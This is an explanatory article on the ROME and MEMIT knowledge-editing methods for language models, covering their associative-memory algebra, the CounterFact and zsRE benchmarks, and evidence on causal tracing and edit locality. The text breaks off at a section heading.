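# Knowledge editing with ROME and MEMIT: how it works and how it damages the text a model writes

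## What it means to edit a fact in a language model

Knowledge editing, also called model editing, means changing particular facts in a trained language model without retraining it. After an edit, a model that used to complete "The Space Needle is located in the city of" with "Seattle" should complete it with "Paris" and otherwise behave as before. *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT* (Meng, Bau and colleagues, 2022) introduced ROME (Rank-One Model Editing), which changes a fact by altering a single matrix of the model's weights, the numbers set during training. *Mass-Editing Memory in a Transformer* (Meng, Sen Sharma and colleagues, 2022) followed with MEMIT, which writes thousands of facts into several matrices at once. Edited models usually give the new answer, but some also begin to repeat words, lose coherence or fail language tasks unrelated to the edited fact.

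### How a transformer arrives at the next token

A GPT-style language model takes a text and assigns a probability to every token (a word or piece of a word) that could come next. To produce a longer text, a program picks a token according to those probabilities, appends it and runs the model again. An error in one step therefore becomes part of the input to the next.

The model itself is a transformer, a stack of $D$ layers (48 of them in GPT-2 XL, the 1.5-billion-parameter model on which Meng and colleagues developed ROME). For each token it holds a vector called the hidden state. Write $h_i^l$ for the hidden state of token $i$ after layer $l$. The starting point $h_i^0$ is the token's embedding, a vector that the model looks up for that token. Each layer then adds two more vectors to it:

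$$h_i^l = \left(h_i^{l-1} + a_i^l\right) + m_i^l$$

The vector $a_i^l$ comes from attention, the only part of the model that carries information between tokens. It reads the hidden states of token $i$ and of the tokens before it, never of those after:

$$a_i^l = \mathrm{attn}^l\left(h_j^{l-1} \text{ for every } j \le i\right)$$

The vector $m_i^l$ comes from the MLP layer (for multilayer perceptron), which processes each token separately and takes the bracketed sum above as its input:

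$$m_i^l = W^l\,\sigma\left(W_{in}^l\,\gamma\left(h_i^{l-1} + a_i^l\right)\right)$$

Here $\gamma$ rescales the incoming vector to a standard size. The first matrix, $W_{in}^l$, lengthens it, from 1,600 numbers to 6,400 in GPT-2 XL. The nonlinearity $\sigma$ then acts on each number separately, suppressing most negative ones, and the second matrix, $W^l$, returns the result to the original length. Some models, such as the 6-billion-parameter GPT-J, run attention and the MLP layer in parallel, so the MLP's input doesn't include $a_i^l$. The editing methods work the same way in both cases.

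After the last layer the model multiplies the hidden state of the final token, $T$, by one more matrix, $W_y$, which gives a score for every token in the vocabulary. The softmax function turns the scores into probabilities that sum to one:

$$P(x_{T+1} \mid x_1, \dots, x_T) = \mathrm{softmax}\left(W_y\, h_T^D\right)$$

ROME and MEMIT change $W$, the second matrix of an MLP layer, on the view that it stores what the model has learned about subjects. In GPT-2 XL, one such matrix has about ten million entries, less than one per cent of the model. But changing it can affect more than one subject, because the model multiplies by the same $W$ at every token of every text, not only in text about the Space Needle, and adds the result to the sum that all later layers take as input.

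### A fact as a triple

Both methods represent a fact as a triple $(s, r, o)$ of subject, relation and object, such as (Space Needle, is located in, Seattle). An edit replaces only the object, changing $(s, r, o)$ to $(s, r, o^*)$, with $o^*$ = Paris in this example. Because a model takes text as input, the editor also needs a prompt that expresses $s$ and $r$ in words, for the model to complete with the object.

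A triple states a fact in only one direction. Meng and colleagues note in the ROME paper that a model stores "The Space Needle is the iconic landmark in Seattle" separately from "The iconic landmark in Seattle is the Space Needle", so changing both takes two edits. Arithmetic, spatial reasoning and knowledge of how to do things do not fit into triples.

### Why edit, and by what means

Models learn some facts incorrectly, and other facts change after training ends. Retraining would fix both problems, but *Rethinking Sequential Locate-Then-Edit* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) notes that it is often prohibitively expensive. One ROME edit to GPT-2 XL, by comparison, takes about two seconds on a single graphics card. To demonstrate MEMIT, Meng and colleagues put the results of the November 2022 American elections into GPT-J within days of the vote. They also gave it 289 facts about which constellation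 a star belongs to, which raised its accuracy on that question from 53% to 86%. ROME's inventors, by contrast, wanted to test where a model stores its facts, and said they did not intend the method for large-scale practical use.

ROME and MEMIT are locate-then-edit methods, which identify the weights that matter for recalling a fact and then calculate a change to them. Fine-tuning instead continues ordinary training on the new facts, and has a reputation for damaging old ones. *Fine-tuning Done Right in Model Editing* (Yang, Tang and colleagues, 2025) traces much of that reputation to the habit of training on each fact until the model has memorised it before moving to the next. By going through all the facts together several times and tuning a well-chosen part of the model, the researchers made 100,000 edits without loss of general ability. Learned editors such as MEND use a second network,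 trained in advance for hours or days, to convert the gradient from fine-tuning (the direction in which training would push the weights) into a more precise change. External memories leave the weights alone, keep the new facts in a separate store and fetch the relevant one when a question comes in. *Revisiting Parameter-Based Knowledge Editing in Large Language Models* (Ren, Song and colleagues, 2026) found that a simple retrieval method of this kind beat every weight-editing method it tested, though it answered more slowly. The case for using ROME and MEMIT today therefore depends less on their being the best way to update a model than on two narrower merits: they add no computation when the model runs, and their algebra is explicit enough to examine exactly where it fails.

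### One edit, many at once, many in a row

Results for an editing method are hard to interpret without knowing how many edits were made to the model and how they were applied. Let $\theta_0$ be the original model's weights, $e_1, \dots, e_n$ the edits, and $E$ the editing method.

- **Single editing** gives $\theta = E(\theta_0, e_1)$, one edit to a fresh model. When Meng and colleagues score ROME on 7,500 facts, they are scoring 7,500 separately edited copies of GPT-2 XL, each with one fact changed.
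- **Batch editing** gives $\theta = E(\theta_0, \{e_1, \dots, e_n\})$, one update computed from all the edits jointly. The edits must not contradict each other: a batch cannot move the Space Needle to both Paris and Rome.
- **Sequential editing** gives $\theta_t = E(\theta_{t-1}, e_t)$ for $t = 1, \dots, n$. Each update starts from the weights that the previous one left behind, together with any damage in them.

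Some studies mix the last two and apply a sequence of batches. Whether edits are applied all at once or in sequence makes a large difference. Liu, Liu and colleagues used MEMIT to make 10,000 edits to Llama-3-8B-Instruct, an open model from Meta. When they applied the edits in a single batch, the model retained both the edits and its language ability. When they applied them one after another, the model had lost both by about the 2,000th edit.

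### CounterFact and zsRE

Most of the facts used in this field come from two datasets. Meng and colleagues built the first, CounterFact, for the ROME paper. Each of its 21,919 records specifies a false fact to write into the model. To make these, they took a true triple of subject, relation and object from an existing collection and replaced the object with another that suits the same relation. They used false facts because the model gives the new object a low probability before the edit, so a success afterwards cannot come from an association the model had already partly learned.

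Record 1067 moves the headquarters of Gazi University from Ankara to Glasgow. It contains:

- the prompt for the edit, "The headquarters of Gazi University is in";
- two rephrasings, such as "Gazi University is headquartered in";
- ten neighbourhood prompts about other subjects for which the old object is the right answer, such as "The headquarter of Turkish Red Crescent is located in";
- openings for free text, such as "One can get to Gazi University's headquarters by navigating", from which researchers compute a fluency score (does the text repeat itself?) and a consistency score (does its vocabulary suit the new fact?).

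The neighbours are included because an edit is most likely to have unintended effects on similar subjects. If the edited model gives Glasgow as the home of the Turkish Red Crescent, the edit has changed more than the fact about Gazi University.

The second dataset, zsRE (for zero-shot relation extraction), is older and consists of questions with true answers. One record pairs the question "What year was Panzer 58 commissioned?" with the answer 1958. It also includes a rephrased question and an unrelated one, about when the Wave Hill walk-off ended. The unrelated question is drawn at random, which makes it a weak test of damage. In the ROME paper, GPT-2 XL's accuracy on such questions was 24.2% before any edit and between 23.2% and 24.9% after editing with seven different methods, although several of those methods did badly on CounterFact's neighbours. The question format also causes a problem.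 Gupta, Rao and Anumanchipalli (2024), in *Model Editing at Scale leads to Gradual and Catastrophic Forgetting*, edited facts in zsRE's form and then tested them as sentences to complete ("The architect of Villa Kampen is"). In about 70% of the cases where the edit had worked, the model could not complete the sentence with the right answer.

### Scoring an edit

CounterFact's three main scores all compare two probabilities, that of the new object $o^*$ and that of the old object $o$:

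- **Efficacy** is the share of edits for which $P(o^* \mid p) > P(o \mid p)$, where $p$ is the prompt used for the edit.
- **Generalisation** is the share of rephrased prompts for which the same inequality holds.
- **Specificity** is the share of neighbourhood prompts $p'$ for which the reverse holds, $P(o \mid p') > P(o^* \mid p')$.

Suppose that after the edit to record 1067 the model ranks Glasgow above Ankara on the original prompt and on one of the two rephrasings, and still ranks Ankara above Glasgow for eight of the ten neighbours. The record then contributes 1 to efficacy, 0.5 to generalisation and 0.8 to specificity. After averaging over all records, researchers combine the three in a harmonic mean:

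$$S = \frac{3}{\frac{1}{\text{efficacy}} + \frac{1}{\text{generalisation}} + \frac{1}{\text{specificity}}}$$

A harmonic mean stays low if any one of its parts is low. The results of Meng and colleagues for single edits to GPT-J, in per cent, make the reason for choosing it plain:

| Method | Efficacy | Generalisation | Specificity | Overall score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No edit | 16.3 | 18.6 | 83.0 | 23.6 |
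| Fine-tuning | 100.0 | 96.6 | 10.3 | 25.5 |
| Fine-tuning with a cap on weight changes | 99.6 | 47.9 | 78.6 | 68.7 |
| ROME | 99.9 | 99.1 | 78.9 | 91.5 |

Plain fine-tuning scores 25.5 here, compared with 69 under an ordinary average, because the fine-tuned model also gives the new answer for nearly every neighbour. ROME's specificity score of 78.9 is about four points below that of the unedited model, which itself reaches only 83.0.

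These tests are easy to pass. An edit counts as effective if the model gives Glasgow a probability of 0.2% and Ankara 0.1%, whatever it would actually write. Liu, Xu and colleagues (2026) argue in *Are We Evaluating the Edit Locality of LLM Model Editing Properly?* that specificity has a similar problem, because the model's answers about a neighbour can change a lot without affecting the score, as long as they don't shift towards the one new object being tested. None of the three scores measures whether the model draws the consequences of an edit, such as placing the Space Needle in France after an edit moves it to Paris. Ren and colleagues measure that separately, as portability.

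The scoring of zsRE is nominally stricter, since the correct answer must be the model's top prediction, but researchers usually test in a way that makes it easier to pass. *The Mirage of Model Editing* (Yang, Sun and colleagues, 2025) found that they usually feed the model the correct answer token by token, so that an early mistake doesn't affect later predictions, and cut off the output at the length of the expected answer. When models generated answers freely and stopped on their own, average success for single edits fell from about 96% to 38.5%. Because of the cut-off, a model that answers "Glasgow" and then repeats the word for the rest of the page passes the usual test.

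Such output is surprising because both methods are designed to limit how much an edit disturbs everything else. Both solve a minimisation problem. ROME looks for the change to $W$ that makes the new fact hold exactly while disturbing the rest of the matrix as little as possible, and MEMIT minimises a single sum that weighs the two aims against each other. Yet in the ROME paper, fifteen volunteers found text from ROME-edited models somewhat less fluent than text from models with capped fine-tuning, a loss that the automatic fluency score did not detect. Gupta and colleagues applied edits one after another and reached a point where a single further edit left the model unable to do any of the language tasks they tested.

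## An MLP layer seen as a store of keys and values

ROME and MEMIT both treat $W$ as a linear associative memory, a matrix that stores pairs of vectors, each made up of a key $k$ and a value $v$, and returns the value when multiplied by its key. The idea dates from 1972, and most of its problems were already apparent then.

### Storing pairs in a matrix

Anderson (1972), in *A Simple Neural Network Generating an Interactive Memory*, modelled one group of neurons that projects to another. When both groups are active, each connection changes in proportion to the product of the activity at its two ends. Kohonen (1972), in *Correlation Matrix Memories*, used the same rule for a store that still works when some of its elements are missing. In matrix form, the rule adds up one outer product (every entry of $v$ times every entry of $k$) for each pair:

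$$W = \sum_i v_i k_i^T$$

To recall the value for $k_j$, multiply:

$$W k_j = \left(k_j^T k_j\right) v_j + \sum_{i \neq j} \left(k_i^T k_j\right) v_i$$

If the keys have length one, the first term is exactly the value being looked up. The second term, which Kohonen called crosstalk, adds every other value to the answer in proportion to the overlap $k_i^T k_j$ between its key and the one in use. The crosstalk is zero if the keys are orthogonal (at right angles to one another), but a space of $d$ dimensions can hold only $d$ such keys.

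Suppose keys have two dimensions, the Space Needle has the key $(1, 0)$ and the Eiffel Tower has the key $(0.6, 0.8)$. The dot product of the two keys is 0.6, so the store returns $v_{\text{Needle}} + 0.6\, v_{\text{Eiffel}}$ for a query about the Space Needle, and the second term mixes in information about Paris.

Kohonen and Ruohonen (1973), in *Representation of Associated Data by Matrix Operators*, got rid of the crosstalk by choosing the matrix differently. Put the keys side by side as the columns of a matrix $K$ and the values as the columns of $V$, and look for the $W$ with the smallest total squared error:

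$$\min_W \left\| WK - V \right\|^2$$

The double bars stand for the square root of the sum of all squared entries. Setting the derivative to zero gives the normal equation, which the pseudoinverse $K^+$ solves:

$$W K K^T = V K^T, \qquad W = V K^+$$

The pseudoinverse is a substitute for the inverse that exists for every matrix; where $KK^T$ has an inverse, $K^+ = K^T (KK^T)^{-1}$. As long as the keys are linearly independent, meaning that none is a weighted sum of the others, this $W$ returns every value exactly, however much the keys overlap. In the example it is

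$$W = v_{\text{Needle}}\,(1,\ -0.75) + v_{\text{Eiffel}}\,(0,\ 1.25)$$

and multiplying it by either key gives the right value with nothing added.

When there are more keys than dimensions, the keys cannot all be linearly independent. If a third landmark has the key $(0, 1)$, that key equals 1.25 times the Eiffel Tower's key minus 0.75 times the Space Needle's. Any matrix that returns the correct values for the first two landmarks must then return $1.25\, v_{\text{Eiffel}} - 0.75\, v_{\text{Needle}}$ for the third, even if the third's correct value is different. In that case, the least-squares matrix gets all three slightly wrong. Kohonen and Ruohonen noted that this is ordinary linear regression of values on keys. A pair that occurs often therefore affects the solution more than a rare one. The normal equation can also be written $(V - WK)K^T = 0$, so the remaining errors are uncorrelated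 with the keys, and no further change to $W$ can reduce the total squared error.

Nearly fifty years later, in *Rewriting a Deep Generative Model*, Bau, Liu and colleagues (2020) applied this to a network that someone else had trained. They treated one layer of an image generator as an associative memory and overwrote single entries while keeping the matrix's error on the old ones as small as possible. One edit made trees grow from the towers of generated churches, and another put hats on horses. David Bau later co-authored both ROME and MEMIT.

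### Keys and values in a transformer

In a language model the key is the vector that enters $W$, and the value is what $W$ returns:

$$k = \sigma\left(W_{in}\,\gamma\left(h + a\right)\right), \qquad m = W k$$

These keys and values are unrelated to the "keys" and "values" in attention. The editing methods read the key at the last token of the subject, where attention has been able to gather the earlier parts of the name. Meng and colleagues propose in the ROME paper that the middle MLP layers respond to this key by outputting stored properties of the subject, and that attention in higher layers carries the result to the end of the prompt.

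In "The Space Needle is located in the city of", the words that express the relation come after the subject. Attention uses only the current and earlier tokens, so the key at "Needle" cannot depend on those words. The key is therefore the same when the sentence goes on to the tower's height or architect, and the value has to contain whatever the layer contributes to all of those answers. To make the model place the Space Needle in Paris, an editor must replace the whole value vector with one that changes the city and, ideally, preserves the rest.

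A key in GPT-2 XL has 6,400 entries and a value has 1,600. In GPT-J, a key has 16,384 and a value has 4,096, so $W$ has about 67 million entries. A layer of GPT-2 XL can thus return freely chosen values for at most 6,400 linearly independent keys. But every token produces a key, so even before any edit the layer receives far more keys than it can match to exact values.

### One memory per neuron, or one store per matrix

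ROME departs here from an older account of MLP layers as memories, which Geva and colleagues put forward in 2021. They treated each neuron as one memory. Write $w_i$ for the $i$-th row of $W_{in}$, $u_i$ for the $i$-th column of $W$ and $x$ for the input to the layer. As *Are Arithmetic Heuristic Neurons Form-Invariant?* (2026) sets out, the layer's output is then a weighted sum with one term for each neuron:

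$$m = \sum_i \sigma\left(w_i \cdot x\right) u_i$$

Geva and colleagues call $w_i$ the key and $u_i$ the value. A row of $W_{in}$ detects some pattern in the text. According to the summary of their findings in *Rethinking Associative Memory Mechanism in Induction Head* (2024), the matching column of $W$ represents a distribution over possible next words. On this account, a layer of GPT-2 XL contains 6,400 memories. Many of them make sense to a human reader. *Transformer Key-Value Memories Are Nearly as Interpretable as Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) reports that they are almost as easy to interpret as the features found by sparse autoencoders, extra networks that researchers train to pick apart a model's internal states.

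For Meng and colleagues, the key is the whole pattern of 6,400 activations and the value is the resulting sum. This is arithmetically consistent with the per-neuron view, which is the special case where each key has only one active neuron. If only neuron $i$ is active, $W$ maps the key to $u_i$. But the two views lead to different edits. If a fact is stored in a few neurons, an edit can find and change those neurons, as Dai and colleagues tried in 2022. If it is stored in the response to a pattern, the edit has to change the column of $W$ for every neuron that takes part in the pattern, including neurons that take part in thousands of other patterns.

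### What the key covariance measures

To protect the contents of the store, an editor would like to have the old keys $K$ and values $V$. Nobody has them, because training leaves no record of what it put into a layer. The least-squares view makes this less of a problem than it seems. Add a change $\Delta$ to a matrix $W$ that satisfies the normal equation, and the error on the old pairs becomes

$$\left\|(W + \Delta)K - V\right\|^2 = \left\|WK - V\right\|^2 + \left\|\Delta K\right\|^2$$

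Multiplying out the left side also produces a cross term, $2\,\mathrm{tr}\left(\Delta K (WK - V)^T\right)$, where tr is the sum of a matrix's diagonal entries. The normal equation makes it zero. What remains is the damage done by the edit:

$$\left\|\Delta K\right\|^2 = \mathrm{tr}\left(\Delta\, C\, \Delta^T\right), \qquad C = K K^T$$

The old values no longer appear, and the old keys matter only through their covariance, $C$. This matrix has a row and a column for each neuron, and each entry measures how strongly a pair of neurons is active together. The covariance is uncentred, meaning that the mean is not subtracted. If many keys point in some direction, $C$ is large there, and changing $W$ along that direction carries a large penalty. Both methods therefore steer their changes towards directions that rarely occur in text, where the penalty is small.

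To estimate $C$ for the ROME paper, Meng and colleagues ran random articles from a Wikipedia snapshot through the model and collected the key at every token until they had 100,000 keys, then averaged $kk^T$ over them. For MEMIT, they multiplied this average by a constant that sets how much weight the old contents get relative to the new. An editor needs to estimate $C$ only once for each layer of a model.

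Gupta, Lu and colleagues (2025) report in *Efficient Knowledge Editing via Minimal Precomputation* that the actual computation for MEMIT is much larger. It uses about 44 million tokens per layer, which takes 36 hours on one graphics card for all the edited layers of GPT-J. The two figures would agree if the 100,000 samples were passages of some 440 tokens each, though the ROME paper describes them as vectors. Both numbers are larger than the methods seem to need. Both methods rely on $C$ having an inverse, which it has once it includes as many independent keys as a key has entries. With roughly twice that number of tokens, 12,800 for GPT-2 XL and 32,000 for GPT-J, Gupta and colleagues got nearly the same editing scores as with 44 million. Llama-2-7B needed about ten times the minimum for reliable results. With small samples, the matrix that MEMIT inverts sometimes had no inverse, which suggests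 that this model's keys are highly correlated.

Gupta and colleagues did not check whether using a smaller sample reduces the model's general ability, so their results don't show that a rough $C$ protects a model as well as a careful one.

### Five premises

Between the algebra and a usable edit stand five assumptions about real models:

1. The trained matrix is close to a least-squares solution for its keys and values.
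2. Keys sampled from ordinary text represent all that an edit must preserve. The MEMIT paper models the stored keys as a random sample of inputs, so whatever Wikipedia seldom calls for gets little protection.
3. A subject has nearly the same key whatever precedes it. Both methods average the key over several random openings and write the new value for that average.
4. Small changes in the layer's output leave the text intact. Squared error counts only the size of a change, while the later layers may be far more sensitive to some changes than to others.
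5. The store is the same as when the editor measured $C$. After one edit this is no longer quite true, because $C$ gives the new fact no special protection against the next edit.

### Is the trained matrix a least-squares solution?

Meng and colleagues assume the first premise without arguing for it. The ROME paper assumes it in an appendix, and the derivation of MEMIT begins by supposing that pre-training sets the weights to the optimum. *Generalizable Model Editing Could Be More Than Direct Generalization* (October 2026) still derives MEMIT in the same way.

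The premise is hard to test because it is unclear which values it refers to. If they are the vectors that the layer now returns, then $V = WK$, the error is zero and every matrix satisfies the premise, even a random one. If they are the values that training was meant to store, nobody can look them up, because training scores only the model's prediction of the next token and sets no target for the output of any one layer.

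Theory gives the premise some support. Kohonen (1974), in *An Adaptive Associative Memory Principle*, showed that learning rules related to gradient descent can produce a memory with optimal selectivity. *Key-value memory in the brain* (2025) reviews a more recent theorem by Irie and colleagues, which covers any linear layer trained by gradient descent. In the notation used here it amounts to

$$W = W_{\text{start}} + \sum_n e_n k_n^T, \qquad e_n = -\eta_n \frac{\partial L}{\partial m_n}$$

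where $n$ runs over everything the layer met in training, $L$ is the loss and $\eta_n$ the size of the training step. This is the sum of outer products from 1972, so the layer really is a key-value store. But it stores errors. What goes in with each key is a correction to the layer's output at that moment, and the location of the Space Needle appears nowhere as an entry.

If training continues until no change to $W$ lowers the loss, the corrections cancel over the training data, so the sum of $\frac{\partial L}{\partial m_n} k_n^T$ is zero. This has the same form as $(V - WK)K^T = 0$. A fully trained $W$ is therefore an exact least-squares solution when the values are its own outputs, each shifted slightly in the direction that would reduce the loss. This is probably the best argument for premise 1, but it is weak, because the finished model defines these values and the same would hold for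 a layer that had nothing to do with facts. Real training also tends to stop before this point, and often shrinks the weights a little at every step, so the sum is usually not exactly zero.

The experiments closest to a direct test used small models. *Do LLMs dream of elephants (when told not to)?* (2024) calculated what a matrix in a small transformer should look like if it were an associative memory, then replaced the trained matrix with the calculated one. Accuracy hardly fell, and the two matrices had similar main directions. However, the matrix was in the attention part of the model, and the replacement was built by adding outer products, not by least squares. *Representation Shattering in Transformers* (2024) examined an MLP layer in a toy model trained on invented facts. Prompts with the same answer had similar keys and similar values, and an unrelated fact lay far from them. This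 is consistent with the key-value view but provides no evidence about squared error.

*Birth of a Transformer* (2023) gives a reason to expect less tidy results in large models. It treats weight matrices as associative memories, which works when the inputs are nearly orthogonal, but the inputs in a real transformer are often sums of many embeddings. Handling such sums calls for a non-linear memory, such as an MLP. ROME and MEMIT keep the MLP's nonlinearity as a fixed step that produces the key, and change only the linear map that follows it.

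ROME writes a single fact almost without fail, but this success does little to support the theory behind the method. *A Unified Framework for Model Editing* (Gupta, Sajnani and Anumanchipalli, 2024) restates the aim of both methods as preserving the layer's present outputs, $WK$, instead of the unknown $V$. This gives the same formulas, because $WK$ satisfies the normal equation automatically. The edits would therefore work just as well on a matrix that was nowhere near a least-squares solution for anything it had learned.

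If Premise 1 holds, keeping the outputs steady is the same as keeping the stored values as accurate as they were. If it fails, the cross term does not vanish, and for a small enough edit it outweighs the squared term that the methods minimise. The edit could then improve or degrade the old contents by an amount that neither method calculates. None of these studies measures the size of the cross term in a working language model.

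### Do the weights hold facts at all?

A more radical doubt is whether MLP layers store facts at all. *MLPs are Hebbians* (2026) treats work on probing and editing models as strong evidence that they do. It adds that the number of facts trained models store grows with model size at the best rate theory allows, though this doesn't show what form the facts are stored in. Niu, Liu and colleagues (2024) disagree in *What does the Knowledge Neuron Thesis Have to do with Knowledge?*. They argue that MLP weights store "token expression patterns", regularities in which words go together, and that these don't amount to knowledge.

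Dai and colleagues had traced individual facts to between two and five neurons by measuring how much each neuron's activation contributes to the probability of the right word. Niu and colleagues first applied the same procedure to grammar, using pairs such as "those horses" and "that horses" in BERT, a model that fills in missing words. They found one neuron for "this" and "that" and another for "these" and "those". Switching off the plural neuron also made "both" and "several" less likely, as well as "scattered", which has no grammatical number but often comes before a plural noun. Grammar was about as localised as facts, and in the same layers. Yet switching off the neurons reversed at most 5.2% of the model's choices, so most of the decision must be made elsewhere.

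Next they used ROME on GPT-2 XL. After an edit that replaced "dentist" with "lawyer", the model recommended a lawyer for a toothache, but still a dentist for tooth pain or odontalgia. After an edit that made Rome the capital of Canada, it still completed "Rome is the capital of" with Italy. A grammar edit was just as narrow. After an edit that made it write "the authors near the taxi drivers is", the model made the same mistake with authors near dancers but not with pilots.

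These results are evidence against the idea that ROME changes what a model believes about dentists, but they are much less of a problem for the view of the layer as an associative memory. "Toothache" and "odontalgia" may well have different keys, and an associative memory returns the new value only for keys that overlap with the edited one. The capital of Canada example fails for the reason Meng and colleagues themselves gave, which is that a triple runs in one direction. The values in an associative memory don't have to be facts, and $C$ doesn't depend on their being facts, since it is computed from the keys of words like "the" and "is" as well as those of famous buildings.

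The result on grammar is the more worrying one for model editing. It comes mostly from single neurons in an older kind of model, but if the same layers help to choose both the city for the Space Needle and the noun after "these", an edit meant to change the city can also disturb the choice of noun, and so spoil sentences on any subject.

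## How the layers to edit are chosen, and whether the choice is justified

The formulas for changing $W$ work in any layer, and GPT-2 XL has 48. To pick one, Meng and colleagues used an experiment called causal tracing, which measures which hidden states carry a fact from the subject to the end of the prompt. Later editing methods adopted the layers chosen this way, or nearby ones. But in 2023, another group found that tracing results hardly predict where an edit will work.

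Layer numbers here start from 0, as in the editing code, so the last layer of GPT-2 XL is layer 47. Some papers count from 1, and the ROME paper uses both conventions. Its plots start at 0, but the layer it calls 18 when describing the edit is layer 17 in the code.

### Causal tracing

The experiment runs the model three times on a prompt such as "The Space Needle is in the city of".

1. In the **clean run**, the model processes the prompt as usual. The researcher saves every hidden state $h_i^l$ and notes $P(o)$, the probability of the right answer, Seattle.
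2. In the **corrupted run**, the researcher adds random noise to the embeddings of the subject's tokens, which hides from the rest of the model what the subject is. The probability of Seattle falls to $P_*(o)$.
3. In the **restored run**, the noise stays, but at one token $i$ and one layer $l$ the researcher overwrites the hidden state with the one from the clean run. The model then finishes the computation without further interference, giving $P_{*,\,h_i^l}(o)$.

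The total effect (TE) is what the noise destroys, and the indirect effect (IE) of a state is how much of that the state brings back on its own:

$$\mathrm{TE} = P(o) - P_*(o), \qquad \mathrm{IE}\left(h_i^l\right) = P_{*,\,h_i^l}(o) - P_*(o)$$

Noise cuts the probability GPT-J gives to "Seattle" from 92.3% to 0.1%, a total effect of 92.2 percentage points. The effect is smaller for most facts. Meng and colleagues traced 1,000 facts that GPT-2 XL completes correctly, repeating each with ten samples of noise. The noise lowered the average probability of the correct answer from 27.0% to 8.5%, a total effect of 18.6 points.

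The most that restoring a single hidden state, out of several hundred, recovered was 8.7 of those points, at layer 15 of the subject's last token. (An appendix gives the restored probability there as 15.0%, which would make the effect only 6.5 points.) States in the last layers at the end of the prompt also had large effects, but that was expected because the model computes its answer from them, so the new finding was the effect at the subject's last token.

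To see which part of a layer was responsible, the researchers restored only what the MLP or the attention had added. Doing this in a single layer had almost no effect, so they restored ten neighbouring layers at a time. At the subject's last token, the average effect peaked at 6.6 points for MLP layers and 1.6 for attention. Attention mattered more at the end of the prompt, around layer 32. The evidence for MLP layers therefore comes from restoring a fifth of the model's layers at once, which is too many to single out one layer.

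Some facts don't follow the averages. When GPT-2 XL recalls who makes Windows Media Player, the decisive token is "Windows", and for the headquarters of Mitsubishi Electric it is "Mitsubishi". ROME and MEMIT still use the last token of the subject. The layer can also change with the phrasing of a fact. *KnowledgeDebugger* (2026) describes two phrasings of the Space Needle's location that traced to layers four apart, and three phrasings of the Eiffel Tower's location that spread over eight layers.

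### Severing the MLP layers

Restoring a state at the subject's last token changes the input to all later layers at that token. In a further test, Meng and colleagues restored the state but froze the MLP outputs at that token at their values from the corrupted run. The restored state then couldn't change the outputs of the later MLP layers, so any effect that disappeared must have depended on those layers.

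When the MLP layers in GPT-2 XL were frozen, states in the lowest layers lost their effect, while those in higher layers kept nearly all of it. This suggests that a low-layer state identifies the subject but still needs the MLP layers to supply the answer, while a higher-layer state already contains what they supply. Freezing attention produced no such shift between low and high layers. The researchers chose layer 17 for ROME, which is the centre of the MLP effect and roughly where the shift happens.

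For MEMIT, Meng and colleagues repeated the test on GPT-J with 501 facts. The gap between the ordinary and the severed effects was largest at layers 3 to 8, so they chose to edit all six. Attention in the earliest layers also had a strong effect at the subject's last token, but freezing it didn't change the curve. They concluded that this attention probably assembles the subject's name and doesn't recall facts about it.

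### From a restored state to a place to edit

Four steps lead from these measurements to an edit:

1. Restoring a state brings the fact back.
2. So the layers around that state compute the fact.
3. So the weights of those layers store it.
4. So an editor should change those weights.

Step 1 is a measurement, though its result depends on the noise. Meng and colleagues used noise with three times the standard deviation of the token embeddings. When they used a third as much, the total effect was too small to divide up. Several other kinds of noise gave similar patterns.

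Step 2 doesn't follow from step 1 alone. A hidden state contains everything that earlier layers have added, so restoring it at layer 15 shows only that the information was added by that layer. The severed test provides much of the missing evidence by showing that MLP layers at the subject's last token are needed to recall the fact.

Step 3, the claim that the middle MLP layers store properties of the subject, has weaker support. The noise removes all information about the subject, not just its city. Restoring an MLP layer that only helped the model recognise "Needle" as the end of "Space Needle" would therefore also bring Seattle back, even if the city came from somewhere else. Meng and colleagues present this step as a hypothesis. They also conjecture that any of these layers could store any fact equally well.

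The hypothesis was tested by editing the model. A successful edit supports step 3 only if step 4 is true, that is, if editing works best where the fact is stored.

### Does tracing predict where an edit succeeds?

Hase, Bansal and colleagues (2023), in *Does Localization Inform Editing?*, tested step 4 one fact at a time. They took 652 CounterFact facts that GPT-J completes correctly and traced each one. For many of them the effect peaked well outside the usual editing range, for instance at layers 0 to 2 or 15 to 19. They then edited each fact separately at nine layers spread over the whole model, including ROME's default, layer 5. To measure success, they took the rise in the new object's probability as a share of the largest rise possible:

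$$\text{rewrite score} = \frac{P_{\text{after}}(o^*) - P_{\text{before}}(o^*)}{1 - P_{\text{before}}(o^*)}$$

The strength of a fact's tracing effect at layer 5 had a slight negative correlation (−0.13) with its rewrite score when that layer was edited. At most other layers, the correlation was close to zero. It should be positive if facts are easiest to change where tracing locates them.

The researchers also fitted regressions to see how much of the variation in the scores the layer and the tracing effect could explain. The results for ROME, in per cent of variance explained, were:

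| Score | Layer alone | Tracing effect alone | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rewrite | 94.7 | 1.6 | 94.8 |
| Paraphrase | 27.9 | 0.1 | 30.3 |
| Neighbourhood | 1.1 | 0.3 | 1.5 |
| Average of the three | 62.0 | 0.3 | 62.9 |

The 94.7% is less impressive than it looks because ROME's average rewrite score was above 96% at every layer tested except the last. Most of the variation must therefore come from the difference between the last layer and the others, which left little for tracing to explain. The paraphrase score is a fairer test because it varied a good deal for reasons other than the layer, and tracing added only 2.4 points there.

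Tracing also did little to predict how well other kinds of edit worked. Hase and colleagues tried erasing a fact, strengthening it, and replacing it with whatever the model had answered under noise. They also tried a task modelled on tracing itself, in which the editor trains the model to give the right answer despite noise on the subject. Knowing the tracing effect helped most in this last task, when they fine-tuned five layers, but it explained only an additional 3.2% of the variance in the rewrite score. The results were much the same with zsRE, with GPT-2 XL, and for the 74 facts whose tracing effects were concentrated in a few layers.

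They conclude that tracing shows where a model carries information about a fact, and that where to intervene is a separate question. Because each layer adds to the same running sum, an edit in one layer may be able to override what five or ten others contribute. *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* (2023) proposes a more specific mechanism, in which an edit like ROME's can open a dormant pathway through an MLP layer, one the model doesn't normally use, whether or not the fact was there before.

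Hase and colleagues acknowledge a problem with their explanation. If information can enter at almost any layer, the order of layers shouldn't matter much, yet swapping them arbitrarily badly damages a transformer. They cite a 2021 study of BERT by Zhao and colleagues as evidence of this damage, while the ROME paper cites the same study for the claim that layers can be swapped with little effect. Both readings can be right if only some swaps are harmless, but then the study can't show that every middle layer is as good as any other.

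### What tracing still gets right

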